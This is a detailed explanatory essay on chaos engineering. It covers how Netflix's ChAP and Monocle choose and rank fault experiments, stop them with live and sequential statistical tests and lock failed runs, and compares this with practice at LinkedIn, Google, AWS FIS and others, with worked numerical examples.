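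In *How Netflix Leverages Multiple Regions To Increase Availability*, Meshenberg considers the loss of a full region very rare. A configuration error that spreads across a region is more likely, and moving customers to another region remedies both. Chaos Kong therefore rehearses what operators would do in an emergency. According to a 2018 O'Reilly conference abstract, redirecting customers once required everyone's attention, including vice-presidents', but had become routine and usually ended with a short email saying all was well.

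"Start small and widen" is partly a lesson Netflix drew from experience and partly a description of what it did. Netflix didn't go through the steps in order, so its success isn't evidence that a company must do so. The advice can still be good, because engineers often work out the safer order by first trying a more dangerous one.

### Changes that reach everyone at once

Netflix now uses the same contained experiments for changes that aren't faults, partly because some changes have no small first step unless engineers create one. A new version of a program can go onto one server at a time, but many services and devices may read the same piece of data. InfoQ's transcript of a Netflix talk on catalogue data describes an extreme case, in which a few pieces of data changed at midnight on 6 January 2016 and Netflix became available in 130 countries.

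According to the abstract of that talk, QCon SF's *Crisis to Calm*, data updates are at least as likely as new code to affect the system. The abstract also mentions "data canaries" as one of Netflix's methods for catching bad data before it causes an outage.

By 2021, ChAP could run this kind of trial too. Tucker explains that a header on a user's requests can make services read from a separate canary copy of the data, while everyone else uses the normal copy. The user sees the new data wherever it appears, so engineers can find out whether it breaks something several services away. They can therefore test a data change on a small scale first, although they still have to decide when to release it to everyone.

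### Other companies

LinkedIn also runs both very small and very large experiments. Strzalkowski's *Request Disruption at LinkedIn* describes a browser extension that lets an engineer make a service fail only in their own view of a page, by adding a delay, returning an error or letting the call time out. The extension never disturbs the service itself, because Strzalkowski's team doesn't want to wake colleagues for an experiment. LinkedIn can inject the same faults through the system it uses to compare versions of its site, which reaches more people but takes longer to set up.

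Another LinkedIn tool slows the network or uses up the processor on a single server. Michael Kehoe, a LinkedIn engineer, told Gremlin's podcast that the company limits the blast radius because one of its principles is "Members First". He described no numerical threshold for widening an experiment. LinkedIn expects engineers to warn any team that might notice the effects, and to agree on what to do if something goes wrong.

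At the other extreme, LinkedIn moves live traffic between its data centres every business day to simulate a disaster. According to the description of a talk by Kehoe (2018), LinkedIn does this because artificial load on individual services hadn't given it enough confidence that a data centre could take the extra traffic. Like Chaos Kong, the exercise is a practised manoeuvre that engineers can reverse. The LinkedIn chapter in Rosenthal and Jones's *Chaos Engineering* (2020) acknowledges that production experiments may unavoidably have a minor effect on users, and advises having a simple recovery plan.

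Google and Amazon are known for large drills. Google's annual disaster test, DiRT, lasts several days and breaks live systems across the company. Google also keeps some key staff from helping, to find out whether their colleagues can manage without them. A technical team reviews the proposed tests and monitors the larger ones, so individual teams don't decide alone. Amazon's game days began under Jesse Robbins, who had trained as a firefighter and wanted engineers to practise for emergencies in a similar way. Teams knew about the drills in advance and could fix weaknesses first. Both companies' drills test staff as well as systems, which an experiment on one engineer's phone can't do.

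Microsoft's Azure Search team had the most explicit grading. In 2015 it described four levels of chaos, which it defined by what happens to the service:

- **Low:** the service recovers with little or no interruption, and any alarm counts as a bug.
- **Medium:** the service recovers but may slow down or become less available, and engineers get a low-priority alert.
- **High:** the service is interrupted, and engineers often have to repair it by hand.
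- **Extreme:** the service loses data, fails badly or fails without raising an alarm.

The team wouldn't let an extreme fault run continuously until engineers had fixed the system enough to move that fault to a lower level. This requirement doesn't depend on the number of users. The same fault can change level as the system improves, so losing a particular server might be extreme in January and low in June.

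### How common is gradual widening?

The two literature reviews give some idea of how often people recommend these practices.

| Recommendation | Fossati and colleagues, 50 sources | Owotogbe and colleagues, 96 sources |
|---|---:|---:|
| Widen or increase complexity gradually | 21 | 25 |
| Run experiments in production | 16 | 12 |
| Contain the impact | 35 | Not a separate activity |

Fossati and colleagues write that their sources "almost unanimously" suggest introducing more complex failures gradually, but their table lists 21 of the 50 sources (42%) for that recommendation. They may mean that nearly everyone who discusses the matter agrees. The category covers both more complicated faults and faults that reach more of the system, so the count doesn't show how many people would raise scope and intensity separately.

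The figures from Owotogbe and colleagues are even less precise. They are the numbers of sources cited for each activity, and other sources that describe it may not have been cited. Neither review measures how many companies widen experiments in practice. In the 2025 review, 32 of the 50 sources come from the websites of vendors, which have a reason to make chaos engineering sound safe.

The low figures for production are more surprising, given how strongly Netflix's engineers insist on experimenting there. Several of the sources that Fossati and colleagues reviewed call experiments on the live system too risky and recommend using a realistic copy. Engineers at DoorDash, the delivery company, also prefer to simulate failures in a test environment and use what they learn to design protections for the live service.

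Only three of the 50 sources in the later review, and three of the 96 in the earlier one, are listed both for gradual widening and for running experiments in production. A source may support something the reviewers didn't list it for, but much of the advice to start small and widen includes no requirement to end with real customers.

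## How the next fault is chosen

When a contained experiment goes well, engineers can widen it or try a different fault. Netflix mostly tries a different fault. Haley Tucker said on Gremlin's podcast that her team doesn't usually add customers to a successful experiment. The team may run it for longer, or repeat it in another region or at another time of day because the mix of devices varies, but it keeps the share of users very small. The choice of fault therefore matters a lot, and a large service has far more possible faults than anyone has time to test.

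Netflix built a service called Monocle to choose faults automatically, after finding that few engineers would do it themselves.

### Why self-service failed

At first, Netflix expected each team to design its own experiments in ChAP. An engineer had to decide where to inject the fault, whether it should be an error, a delay or both, and which measurements to compare. Nora Jones recalls in GOTO's *Getting Started with Chaos Engineering* that people found ChAP's "giant form" for these choices daunting. The four people on the chaos team thought about experiments all the time, but other engineers did so perhaps once every few months.

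The chaos team tried to help by meeting service teams in person to design experiments together. Jones says this took a really long time because nobody could keep all the relevant details in their head. Hochstein reports that teams didn't start using the tool after these sessions either. Most of its users were on the team that had built it.

Tucker says the owners of a few large clusters wanted to run more experiments, but the clusters had so many dependencies that setting up, running and analysing the experiments was tedious. Her team wanted those owners to spend their time fixing problems instead. O'Reilly's *Automate Experiments to Run Continuously*, a chapter of the Netflix engineers' book, describes the automatic creation of experiments as an aspiration, but by 2018 Monocle was creating them.

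### What Monocle collects

Monocle starts by listing a service's clients and Hystrix commands, both of which it counts as dependencies. A client is the code that makes a network call to another service. A Hystrix command is a wrapper that Netflix engineers put around code that might fail, such as a client, and it can have its own timeout and a fallback.

Monocle finds the dependencies by tracing real requests, since a list of every library in the service would be too long. It adds each dependency's timeouts, retries, traffic and recent response times. It also estimates whether the dependency is safe to fail by checking that a fallback exists and has worked recently (within the last four days, according to Tucker). If the fallback has been failing, Monocle reports this to the service's owners and doesn't run the experiment.

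This information was useful by itself. For example, one warning is about a wrapper that times out after 1,000 milliseconds, although the client inside it may take up to 4,000. An engineer can correct that without running an experiment. Jones says the team also began to recognise faulty settings from earlier experiments, so it needed fewer new experiments.

### Three faults for each dependency

Basiri and colleagues list three kinds of experiment that Monocle generates. P99 in the table is the time within which 99% of calls finish.

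| Fault | Size of the delay, as the paper words it | What the experiment tests |
|---|---|---|
| Outright failure | No delay | Whether the fallback works |
| Delay just under the timeout | "highest timeout - P99 latency over the past 7 days + 5% buffer" | Whether the service copes when calls are slow but succeed |
| Delay that exceeds the timeout | "highest configured timeout + 5% buffer" | Whether the service copes when every call times out |

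A delay just under the timeout is worth testing because many services normally never come close to the timeout. Jones showed the audience a dependency whose calls usually finished in a small fraction of the time allowed, and asked whether the service would cope if they took nearly all of it.

FIT adds its delay before the real call, so Monocle has to subtract the call's normal duration from the timeout. If the timeout is 1,000 milliseconds and the P99 is 200, a delay of 800 milliseconds makes a call that normally takes 200 finish exactly at the timeout.

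The "5% buffer" is ambiguous, because the paper doesn't say what it is 5% of, or whether it makes the delay longer or shorter:

| Possible meaning | Injected delay | Total time for a call that normally takes 200 ms |
|---|---:|---:|
| Add 5% of the difference | 840 ms | 1,040 ms |
| Add 5% of the timeout | 850 ms | 1,050 ms |
| Increase the P99 by 5% before subtracting it | 790 ms | 990 ms |

Only the last version keeps 99% of calls under the timeout, so it is probably what the engineers meant. With the other two, calls that normally take more than about 150 or 160 milliseconds would time out, so the experiment would partly test the fallback.

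"Highest timeout" is also unclear when a wrapper and its client have different limits. With the 1,000-millisecond wrapper and the 4,000-millisecond client, a delay just under the client's limit would far exceed the wrapper's.

Adding 5% to the 1,000-millisecond timeout gives a delay of 1,050 milliseconds, so every call times out. A viewer might see the same fallback as after an outright failure, but the delay can also cause a thread shortage like the one described earlier.

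### How Monocle ranks experiments

Monocle gives each dependency a criticality score, and then uses it to give each experiment a priority score:

criticality = dependency type × share of requests × retry factor × linked dependencies

priority = criticality × safety × experiment weight

| Factor | Value |
|---|---|
| Dependency type | 100 for a wrapper, 1 for a client |
| Share of requests that use it (highest in the past 7 days) | 0 if under 0.1%; 10 if under 1%; 100 if under 10%; otherwise 1,000 |
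| Retry factor | 1 + the number of retries |
| Linked dependencies | The number of clients in the wrapper, or of wrappers around the client |
| Safety | +1 if safe, −1 if unsafe |
| Experiment weight | 3 for outright failure, 2 for a delay just under the timeout, 1 for a delay that exceeds it |

For example, a wrapper that 40% of requests use, with one retry and two clients inside it, has a criticality of 100 × 1,000 × 2 × 2 = 400,000. If it is safe to fail, the outright failure scores 400,000 × 1 × 3 = 1,200,000. The delay just under the timeout scores 800,000, and the delay that exceeds it scores 400,000.

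Suppose the same share of requests use one of the two clients, with the same single retry. The client's criticality is 1 × 1,000 × 2 × 1 = 2,000, so failing it outright scores only 6,000. Wrappers come first because the team wants to check the fallbacks they contain before anything else.

These numbers only rank experiments. An experiment that scores 1,200,000 isn't necessarily 200 times as likely to find a weakness as one that scores 6,000. The engineers chose the values by judgement, and their paper includes no test of whether high-scoring experiments find more problems.

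The traffic bands produce some odd results. A dependency used by 10% of requests scores ten times as much as one used by 9.9%, and the same as one used by every request. Below 0.1%, the score is zero, so Monocle doesn't run the experiment. Tucker explains that the team doesn't want to bother with a call that happens once a minute or once a week. But the cut-off is a percentage, so in a service with 50,000 requests a second, it also excludes a dependency that receives 25 calls a second.

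### What counts as unsafe

If the wrapper in the example had no fallback, Monocle would mark the failure experiment unsafe. The priority score would be negative, and Monocle would never run the experiment, however important the dependency.

Monocle also excludes an experiment if its data about the dependency are out of date, if the dependency is a client with no wrapper, or if engineers have put the dependency on an exclusion list. It does the same if engineers have recorded that the dependency's failure is known to affect video starts, downloads, logins or sign-ups.

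The rule for delays is looser. A delay experiment is unsafe if the dependency has no fallback and its timeout also needs adjusting. A missing fallback alone isn't enough, which makes sense for a short delay because the call should still succeed. But if the same rule covers delays longer than the timeout, Monocle could make every call time out with no fallback. That would be much like the outright failure it doesn't run, and the paper doesn't cover this case.

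Tucker's QCon New York slides, *Learning to Bend but Not Break at Netflix*, show why delays are worth testing even without a fallback. An experiment that added 376 milliseconds of delay revealed a problem in how the playback service called the licence service, which was involved in 88.85% of the cluster's traffic. The engineers tested their fix in ChAP before releasing it. After a day, one engineer reported that every negative measurement for the wrapper around that call had improved drastically.

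### Importance comes before mildness

For the wrapper in the example, Monocle makes every call fail before it tries a delay that the calls should survive. It also tests heavily used dependencies before minor ones. An engineer who wanted to increase the risk gradually might do the opposite, starting with a short delay to a dependency that few requests use.

The team's order suits what it wants to find. Monocle looks for dependencies that Netflix believes it can lose, and starts with those where being wrong would do the most harm. One example in Tucker's slides is the service that supplies the small "HD" and "5.1" badges beside a film. Its engineers considered it non-critical, and it had a fallback, but it turned out to be critical. A short delay might not have revealed this, because a fallback doesn't run while calls still succeed.

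This order would be reckless if the first experiment reached every user. But ChAP keeps the scope small and Monocle checks for safety, so Netflix has less need to keep the intensity low too.

Before each run, Monocle checks that the experiment isn't already running, hasn't run within a set number of days, and isn't locked after an earlier failure. The waiting period gives lower-ranked experiments a turn. Tucker's slides also list "aging" as a ranking factor, which suggests that an experiment could move up the list as it waits, but the published formula doesn't include aging.

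Uber's nightly tests follow a similar safety rule, injecting faults only where the customer should still be able to finish the task (*Scaling Mobile Chaos Testing with AI-Driven Test Execution*, 2026). Uber started with failures and timeouts in non-critical services. The tests found 23 weaknesses that Uber hadn't detected by other means, so even faults that engineers expect to be harmless can be worth trying.

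### What automation leaves out

A rule that excludes faults believed to be harmful also excludes some useful experiments. Basiri and colleagues acknowledge that Monocle covers a smaller range of faults than someone who knows each service could. For example, an engineer may know that a dependency without a fallback is used only after a film has started, and that losing it would do little harm. Monocle detects only the missing fallback, so it excludes the experiment.

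Engineers can also start from a past failure. Jones describes a sign-up problem that appeared intermittently at night, during certain releases. Engineers reproduced it by adding 500 milliseconds of delay, then found the cause in the logs. Monocle's scores don't factor in past incidents, and it would not have run that experiment because of the known effect on sign-ups. Jones later studied Netflix's incidents, partly in the hope of using them to set priorities.

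Engineers sometimes have good reason to inject a fault they expect to be harmful. *The Data Canary* (Amados, 2026) describes how Netflix tested a system for catching corrupted catalogue data before it reaches all viewers. Engineers corrupted the data for about 0.2% of global traffic, including by blocking high-profile titles, while operations staff stood by. They expected the fault to cause errors and wanted to know whether the new system would detect and block the corrupted data, which it did within four minutes.

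Monocle's three experiments also involve only one dependency at a time, but Tucker says most Netflix outages are "some crazy combination of things going wrong". Combinations are hard to cover. A service with 50 dependencies has 50 × 3 = 150 single-fault experiments, which take about nine eight-hour days if each runs for half an hour, one after another. The same service has 1,225 pairs of dependencies, each with nine combinations of faults, so testing every pair would take 11,025 experiments and nearly 700 days.

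Netflix has also used lineage-driven fault injection to search for combinations of faults. *FastFI* (2026) explains that this method turns the search for the smallest harmful combination into a logic problem, so engineers don't have to try every pair. Tucker says Monocle works differently.

Designing an experiment by hand can also be useful even if nobody runs it. When Jones moved to Slack, a team there wanted to test its introduction of Envoy, the proxy mentioned earlier. About three-quarters of the way through the preparation, the team realised from her questions that it wasn't ready to introduce Envoy. That conversation wouldn't have happened if the experiment had been automatic.

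*ChaosEater* (2025) uses language models to design experiments. In one case study, the system planned an experiment, found a weakness, changed the application's configuration and ran another experiment to confirm the fix. This could reduce the work of writing experiments, but the model would still need information about the service that only its engineers have.

### The cost of false alarms

Monocle's early results were encouraging. Tucker's slides list 14 vulnerabilities and no outages, but don't give the number of experiments it took to find them. Among the problems found, Basiri and colleagues mention badly set timeouts and services that were more important to the business than their owners intended.

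However, someone has to check the alarms that automatic experiments produce. If Monocle sent service teams too many false alarms, the teams would stop trusting it. In QCon New York's *UNBREAKABLE*, Tucker says this makes measurements with little traffic especially hard to use. A member of the central team therefore examined each apparent weakness before reporting it, work that Basiri and colleagues call "time-consuming and tedious". The team that built the platform never had more than four software engineers.

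Suppose Monocle runs 100 experiments, five of which involve a real weakness. If the statistical test detects 80% of real weaknesses and raises a false alarm in 5% of the other experiments, the team should expect four genuine alarms and about five false ones. If only one experiment involves a real weakness, there will still be about five false alarms, and probably one genuine alarm.

The safety rule makes this ratio worse. Monocle protects customers by excluding the faults most likely to cause trouble, so most of the remaining experiments should pass. As the services become more reliable, the team spends more of its time on false alarms.

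Genuine alarms also take time to investigate. Tucker describes a failed call several services away from the customer. Every service in between may pass the fallback along correctly, but if the viewer's television can't handle it, the error appears there and an engineer has to trace it back to the original call. Monocle found plenty of problems, but the team kept switching it off because its engineers couldn't analyse them fast enough.

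Netflix settled on running some experiments automatically and letting engineers start others themselves. Teams are more interested in starting their own before the holidays, when they want to check their dependencies. By 2021, according to Tucker, ChAP gave engineers logs, error details and links to other debugging tools after a failed experiment, so they could find the cause without exposing more customers to the fault.

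## When an experiment is stopped

Netflix's early failure experiments had no automatic stop. Jones recalls that engineers would start one, cross their fingers and sit in a war room watching graphs. ChAP replaced this with four kinds of rule:

- **Entry rules** set out when an experiment may start.
- **Caps** limit how much all experiments together can affect.
- **Abort conditions** end an experiment that is hurting users.
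- **Re-entry rules** set out when a failed experiment may run again.

### Before an experiment starts

The most basic entry rule is that Monocle does not run an experiment if it predicts harm to users, for instance because a dependency has no fallback. ChAP runs experiments only on weekdays between 9 and 5. Basiri and colleagues explain that engineers can respond faster when they are already at work. Netflix also marks quiet periods on a calendar, though Tucker told Gremlin's podcast that an engineer can override them.

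ChAP runs no experiments during a failover, when Netflix moves customers out of a troubled region and into the other two. When it detects that a failover is starting, it shuts down the experiments in progress and keeps the rest in a queue. Tucker's team doesn't want to add to an existing problem. A failover also breaks ChAP's assumptions about traffic. In the bookmarks example, each canary server handles nine-tenths of a normal server's load. If a failover increases the region's traffic by half, each canary server's load rises to 135% of the normal level, and the servers might fail from overload regardless of the injected fault.

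Another entry rule is to run an experiment only where its harm can be measured. In 2021, Tucker said Netflix didn't run sticky canaries on its sign-up services because it couldn't monitor sign-ups well enough. Not starting is safer in that case, because an abort condition can't protect people from harm that nobody is measuring.

The cap limits all concurrent experiments to a combined 5% of the traffic in any region. Without it, 50 teams could each run a cautious experiment on 1% of users and expose half of Netflix's customers to faults. The cap leaves room for five such experiments in a region, or only two if the baseline users count towards the limit. It limits how many people receive a fault directly, but it can't prevent a fault from spreading through a shared database.

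### The automatic stop

Once an experiment is running, ChAP has to detect serious harm quickly. Suppose ten people a second in the canary group press play and the fallback fails completely. Netflix's main monitoring system, which has a five-minute delay, would show nothing until 3,000 attempts had failed. With a five-second delay, the first sign would come after 50 failed attempts.

ChAP therefore gets its second-by-second counts from a separate system called Mantis, which processes events as they happen. Zuul reports each request to Mantis, and other services report whether each video started, so Mantis can match each event to its group. The counts are only seconds old and cover downloads as well as streaming.

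The dashboard Tucker shows has separate figures for streaming measured at Netflix's servers and at customers' devices. The two can differ, because a server may send a stream that a television fails to play. In one experiment, successful starts fell on both measures, successful downloads fell, and download errors rose. ChAP stopped the experiment after about two and a half minutes. It marks experiments that don't run to completion as "short" and reports which measurement triggered the stop.

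Tucker says a stop typically takes two to three minutes. Netflix's ordinary canaries, which test new software, take about 20 minutes to catch a problem. They rely on metrics that arrive once a minute and on indirect measures such as processor use.

ChAP's live test is cruder than Kayenta's final analysis. The live test checks only whether users are suffering enough to justify stopping the experiment. If they aren't, the experiment continues, and Kayenta later checks many more measurements for smaller differences.

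This division makes sense, but it can let mild harm continue for the whole experiment. A fault that lowers the success rate from 99% to 98.9% is unlikely to trigger a crude test.

People can stop experiments too. Netflix has a button that stops all of them, and anyone in the company can press it. Tucker's reason is that nobody should waste time during an outage debating whether an experiment caused it.

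### Why Netflix raised the threshold

The live test counts errors as well as successes. One faulty device can distort the error count, so Basiri and colleagues had to substantially raise the error threshold that triggers the automatic stop. Hochstein also lists stop thresholds among the settings that needed a lot of tuning.

Netflix hasn't published the thresholds, but invented figures show how one broken device can distort the comparison. Suppose each group normally reports ten errors a minute, and ChAP stops the experiment if the canary group reports at least ten more than the baseline group. A broken television that retries every five seconds adds 12 errors a minute. It can stop the experiment by itself if it is in the canary group, or hide 12 errors a minute caused by the injected fault if it is in the baseline group.

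Raising the threshold to 30 extra errors prevents the false stop. But in the manifest failure described earlier, devices reported about four errors for each successful start that Netflix lost. At that rate, a fault that kept seven films a minute from starting would produce 28 extra errors, and the experiment would continue.

Counting users with errors would reduce the problem, since the broken television would then count once. It would also discard some information, because a viewer who gets ten errors is worse off than one who gets a single error. Basiri and colleagues don't mention trying this method.

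### Why repeated checking causes false alarms

Even if every device behaved well, chance alone could trigger an automatic stop. When a fault has no effect, the two groups will still differ slightly, and the difference will rise and fall as results come in. A standard test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if engineers use it once. If they use it five times and stop at the first alarm, the chance is higher, because any of the five tests could happen when the difference is unusually large.

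The chance of at least one false alarm across the five tests is about 14%. It would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, if each test used new data, but each test includes the data from the previous ones, so the results tend to agree.

Doctors met this problem long before software engineers did. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, surveyed 40 cancer trials and found that 33 analysed their results while the trial was still running. Most had no agreed rule for stopping early. He calculated how quickly false alarms accumulate, and how strict each test must be to keep the overall chance at 5%:

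| Number of looks | Chance of a false alarm, testing at 5% each time | Level needed at each look to keep the overall chance at 5% |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.94% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.58% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.06% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |
| 100 | 37% | Not listed |
| 1,000 | 53% | Not listed |

At the stricter level for five looks, the difference has to exceed about 2.41 standard errors instead of 1.96. Pocock applies this to a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma. At the fifth and last look, tumours had shrunk in 31 of 59 patients on one combination and 23 of 67 on the other. The difference would have been significant at the 5% level in a single test, but it wasn't large enough for a trial with five looks. Pocock considers the result "interesting but inconclusive".

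This correction works only if the researchers decide in advance how many times they will look, which is reasonable for a committee that meets twice a year. ChAP receives new figures every second, so it could look 1,800 times in a half-hour experiment. An ordinary 5% test can't simply be repeated that often, because it would stop more than half of all harmless experiments. ChAP's crude test may not work like this, so that figure isn't an estimate of its real false-alarm rate.

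Netflix's developers made the same mistake with ordinary canaries. Kayenta uses tests such as the Mann-Whitney U test, which ranks the measurements from both groups together and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. Engineers should run such a test once per experiment, but Lindon and colleagues found that developers were running them repeatedly, hoping to catch problems early.

Lindon and colleagues simulated 100 experiments in which the two groups were identical. They tested for a difference at the 5% level after every new pair of measurements, up to 5,000 per group. The Mann-Whitney test raised a false alarm in 57 experiments, and Kolmogorov-Smirnov, another standard test, did so in 64. The sequential test they recommend raised none.

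### How a sequential test works

A sequential test remains valid however often engineers check the results, because its threshold stays far enough above an ordinary test's to allow for every check they might make.

The Netflix version compares the whole range of measurements. For video delays, it calculates the share of viewers in each group who waited less than one second, less than two seconds, and so on for every possible wait, then finds the largest gap between the groups. If 80% of baseline viewers and 70% of canary viewers waited less than two seconds, and no other wait has a bigger gap, the result is ten percentage points.

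With n measurements in each group and a 5% limit on false alarms, the formula in the paper for a single test simplifies to:

gap needed = 2.96 ÷ √n

The version for continuous checking is:

gap needed = 1.7 × √[(8.86 + ln(1 + ln n)) ÷ n]

Here ln is the natural logarithm. In both formulas, the required gap shrinks as data accumulate, because chance has less effect on a large sample. The extra logarithms in the second formula allow for future looks at the data. A drifting difference will eventually reach any fixed number of standard errors, so the threshold, measured in standard errors, has to keep rising. But it can rise very slowly. Between 100 and 100,000 measurements, ln(1 + ln n) increases only from 1.7 to 2.5.

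| Measurements per group | Gap needed, one test | Gap needed, continuous checking |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 30 points | 55 points |
| 1,000 | 9.4 points | 17.8 points |
| 10,000 | 3.0 points | 5.7 points |
| 100,000 | 0.9 points | 1.8 points |

Continuous checking therefore requires a gap nearly twice as large for the same amount of data. If the observed gap stays at ten points, a single test needs about 880 measurements per group and the sequential test needs about 3,200. Continuous checking helps when the harm is much greater than expected. With a gap of 60 points, engineers can stop after 100 measurements instead of waiting for the planned end.

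If a fault is harmless, a test that stops only when it finds a difference could run forever. Lindon and colleagues therefore add a second stopping rule. The developer chooses a difference too small to matter, and the test also stops once it can rule out anything larger. If that tolerance is five percentage points, the test needs at most about 52,000 measurements per group. If it is one point, the maximum is about 1.3 million, compared with 350,000 for a single test at the end.

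Lindon and colleagues describe two faulty versions of the Netflix app that the test caught. One increased the median delay before a video started by at least 11 milliseconds, and possibly by as much as 255. The test detected this after about 65 seconds. The other stopped playback on several kinds of device. The test detected that in about 11 seconds by measuring the time between successive successful starts, which lengthens when fewer videos start. The existing method would have taken 30 minutes or more in both cases.

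These improvements are striking, but two successes don't show how quickly the method finds problems in general. Both examples come from app releases, and the paper doesn't say whether ChAP uses the same test to stop fault experiments.

A sequential test wouldn't solve the problem of the broken television, either. Its guarantee assumes that the measurements are independent, and 12 errors a minute from one device are not. The test for successful starts also assumes a steady rate of starts. That is reasonable over 11 seconds, but less so for a rarely used device, where the test might need hours of data and viewing rises and falls in that time. Lindon and Malek have developed sequential tests for counts whose rate changes over time.

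Companies whose data arrive less often may not need continuous checking. In *Choosing a Sequential Testing Framework*, Schultzberg and Ankargren advise choosing a method partly by whether data arrive in batches or as a stream. An experiment that produces one batch every five minutes for half an hour gives only six chances to check the results, and a correction like Pocock's could handle those.

The 5% limit is also debatable for a chaos experiment. Engineers might reasonably accept more false alarms in return for faster stops, because a false stop wastes half an hour, while a missed stop leaves customers with a broken service. But at Netflix each false alarm also creates work for a person, which limits how many engineers can accept.

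### Starting again

Netflix locks a failed experiment because returning it to Monocle's list would be dangerous. The experiment would have the same high priority as before, and Monocle would eventually repeat it on a new group of customers.

The sources differ slightly on what unlocks it. Basiri and colleagues say that a user must have looked at the failure. Jones describes a stricter rule, under which someone must mark the failure as resolved and confirm that they have made any necessary fixes. The weaker rule is enough for a false alarm, where there is nothing to fix, but the stricter one is better for a real weakness, because a user could look at a broken fallback without repairing it.

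Jones also said the team was working on a way to automatically record a failed experiment's effect as a known impact of the dependency. Monocle doesn't run experiments with known impacts, so a failure would also prevent future experiments on that dependency. Someone would need to remove the record after repairing the fault, or Monocle would never test the repair.

### Stop conditions in a cloud service

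Netflix built these rules for its own system. AWS sells its Fault Injection Service (FIS) for general use and leaves more of the decisions to customers.

| | Netflix's ChAP and Monocle | AWS FIS |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic stop | Compares viewing in the canary and baseline groups | Uses alarms that the customer sets |
| Stop everything | A button that anyone in the company can press | A "safety lever" for each account and region |
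| Block new experiments | Outside working hours and during failovers | While the safety lever is on |
| After a failure | Locked until a person has reviewed it | The customer can start a new experiment from the same template |

In FIS, a stop condition is an alarm with a threshold, and FIS stops the experiment if the alarm goes off. AWS tells customers to define the steady state first, using a measure such as response time, processor load or the number of retries, and then to set an alarm for when performance becomes unacceptable.

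When response time crosses a fixed threshold, engineers can't tell from that alone whether the injected fault caused the slowdown, because there is no baseline group for comparison. This is acceptable for safety, since an unrelated slowdown is also a good reason to stop the experiment, but engineers can't treat every stop as evidence of a weakness.

The protection also depends on what the customer chooses to measure. An alarm on processor load might not go off while users see error messages. FIS lets a customer set the stop condition to "none", and then no alarm will end the experiment.

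The safety lever, which AWS introduced in September 2024 (AWS, 2024), covers some of the same situations as Netflix's entry rules. A customer can switch it on before a sale or a product launch, or during an outage. It stops every running experiment in the account and region and cancels any that try to start. It is off by default and, once on, stays on until the customer switches it off by hand.

FIS won't resume a stopped experiment, but according to AWS, the customer can start a new one from the same template. The customer therefore needs its own rule that somebody must investigate first. If a script starts the experiment every night, a stop condition will limit the damage each night but won't prevent more damage the next night.

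### What stopping does not undo

Jones says that when ChAP stops an experiment early, customers experience it as more of a blip. That is true of many faults ChAP injects, because they consist only of errors and delays, but some effects can outlast the faults.

In an example from Basiri and colleagues, the 900-millisecond delay described earlier used up all the threads for a dependency, and the circuit breaker opened and stayed open for a period. Removing the delay would not have closed it immediately. ChAP largely avoids the consequences by sending users back to the original servers and deleting the canary servers. This isn't possible when an experiment runs on ordinary servers.

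Queued work can take much longer to clear. Suppose a service receives 1,000 jobs a second and can process 1,200. If a fault stops it for five minutes, 300,000 jobs build up. Once engineers remove the fault, the service can process only 200 more jobs a second than it receives, so clearing the queue takes 25 minutes. If the service processes jobs in order, new ones wait behind old ones until the queue clears, half an hour after the fault began.

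Caches can also prolong the effects of a fault. If a service stores a fallback answer for an hour, users may keep getting it for up to an hour after the real answer is available again. Engineers can clear the cache, but then every request goes to the database at once, which may overload it.

Data lost during an experiment may be unrecoverable. If an experiment blocks the calls that save a viewer's position in a film, stopping the experiment lets Netflix save new positions but doesn't recover the ones it failed to record. Engineers could restore those only from another copy, such as a log of the failed requests.

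Some faults are single actions, so there is nothing to switch off when the experiment stops. *Fault Injection Service (FIS)*, a documentation page for LocalStack, software that imitates AWS, distinguishes continuing API errors from one-time events such as stopping a server. FIS can undo some of these events, for instance by restarting the server after a set time, but not all.

A fault that looks easy to reverse may not be. Google's *Emergency Response* describes a test in which engineers blocked access to one database out of a hundred, hoping to find services that nobody knew depended on it. Within minutes, people inside and outside Google couldn't use important systems. The engineers aborted the test at once and tried to restore the old permissions, but failed. They had to restore access to the database's copies by another method, while developers worked on a faulty software library. Full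 recovery took up to an hour.

The engineers had reviewed the test thoroughly and believed its scope was small. They were also right to stop it. But they had never tried the rollback procedure in a test environment, and it was flawed.

In another of Google's examples, recovery took much longer than stopping. During a routine test of automation, a bug sent the machines in many small server installations around the world to have their disks wiped. Engineers disabled the automation and moved all traffic elsewhere within an hour, so users noticed slower responses at most. Rebuilding most of the lost capacity took three days, and the last machines were expected to take another month or two.

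After the database test, Google began requiring engineers to test their rollback procedures thoroughly before any test on that scale.

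## What a passed small experiment proves

Google's engineers expected little to happen when they blocked one database out of a hundred. Any team that widens an experiment makes a similar prediction, that a system which handled the fault at this level will probably handle a little more. This is a good inference when harm grows in proportion to the fault. But software often works well up to some limit and fails beyond it, and an experiment below the limit can look the same whether the limit is close or far away.

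### A delay that uses up the threads

Engineers can calculate some of these limits in advance. Little's law, a basic result in the theory of queues, gives the average number of calls in progress:

calls in progress = calls per second × seconds each call takes

Zalando's *How to set an ideal thread pool size* (2019) uses Little's law to calculate how much traffic a service can take. If each request occupies a thread for 55 milliseconds, 22 threads can handle 22 ÷ 0.055 = 400 requests a second. The same law gives the longest delay a service can absorb.

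Suppose a service makes 30 calls a second to a dependency and has ten threads for them, the default in Netflix's Hystrix library. The calls are normally so quick that only the injected delay matters, and the timeout is longer than any delay in the table.

| Injected delay | Threads needed on average | Calls rejected if they arrive evenly | Calls rejected if they arrive at random |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
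| 100 ms | 3 | None | 0.1% |
| 300 ms | 9 | None | 17% |
| 350 ms | 10.5 | 9% | 24% |
| 900 ms | 27 | 63% | 65% |

With evenly spaced calls, the service rejects none at 300 milliseconds but some at 350. Real calls come in bursts, so the last column is more realistic. It uses Erlang's loss formula, which telephone engineers devised to predict how often callers would find every line busy. In that column, rejections start earlier and increase more gradually, which warns anyone who is counting them.

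Viewers may not notice that warning, because Hystrix answers each rejected call with a fallback if there is one, as Steeltoe's *Netflix Hystrix* explains. A circuit breaker can then make the change abrupt again. If it opens when half the calls fail, a 350-millisecond delay removes up to a quarter of the service's normal answers, while a 900-millisecond delay removes all of them until the breaker closes.

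Netflix found a weakness of this kind with the 900-millisecond delay described earlier. The timeout was too long for the size of the thread pool, and far longer than 99% of calls normally took. Netflix fixed the problem by shortening the timeout. Basiri and colleagues don't give the traffic or the number of threads.

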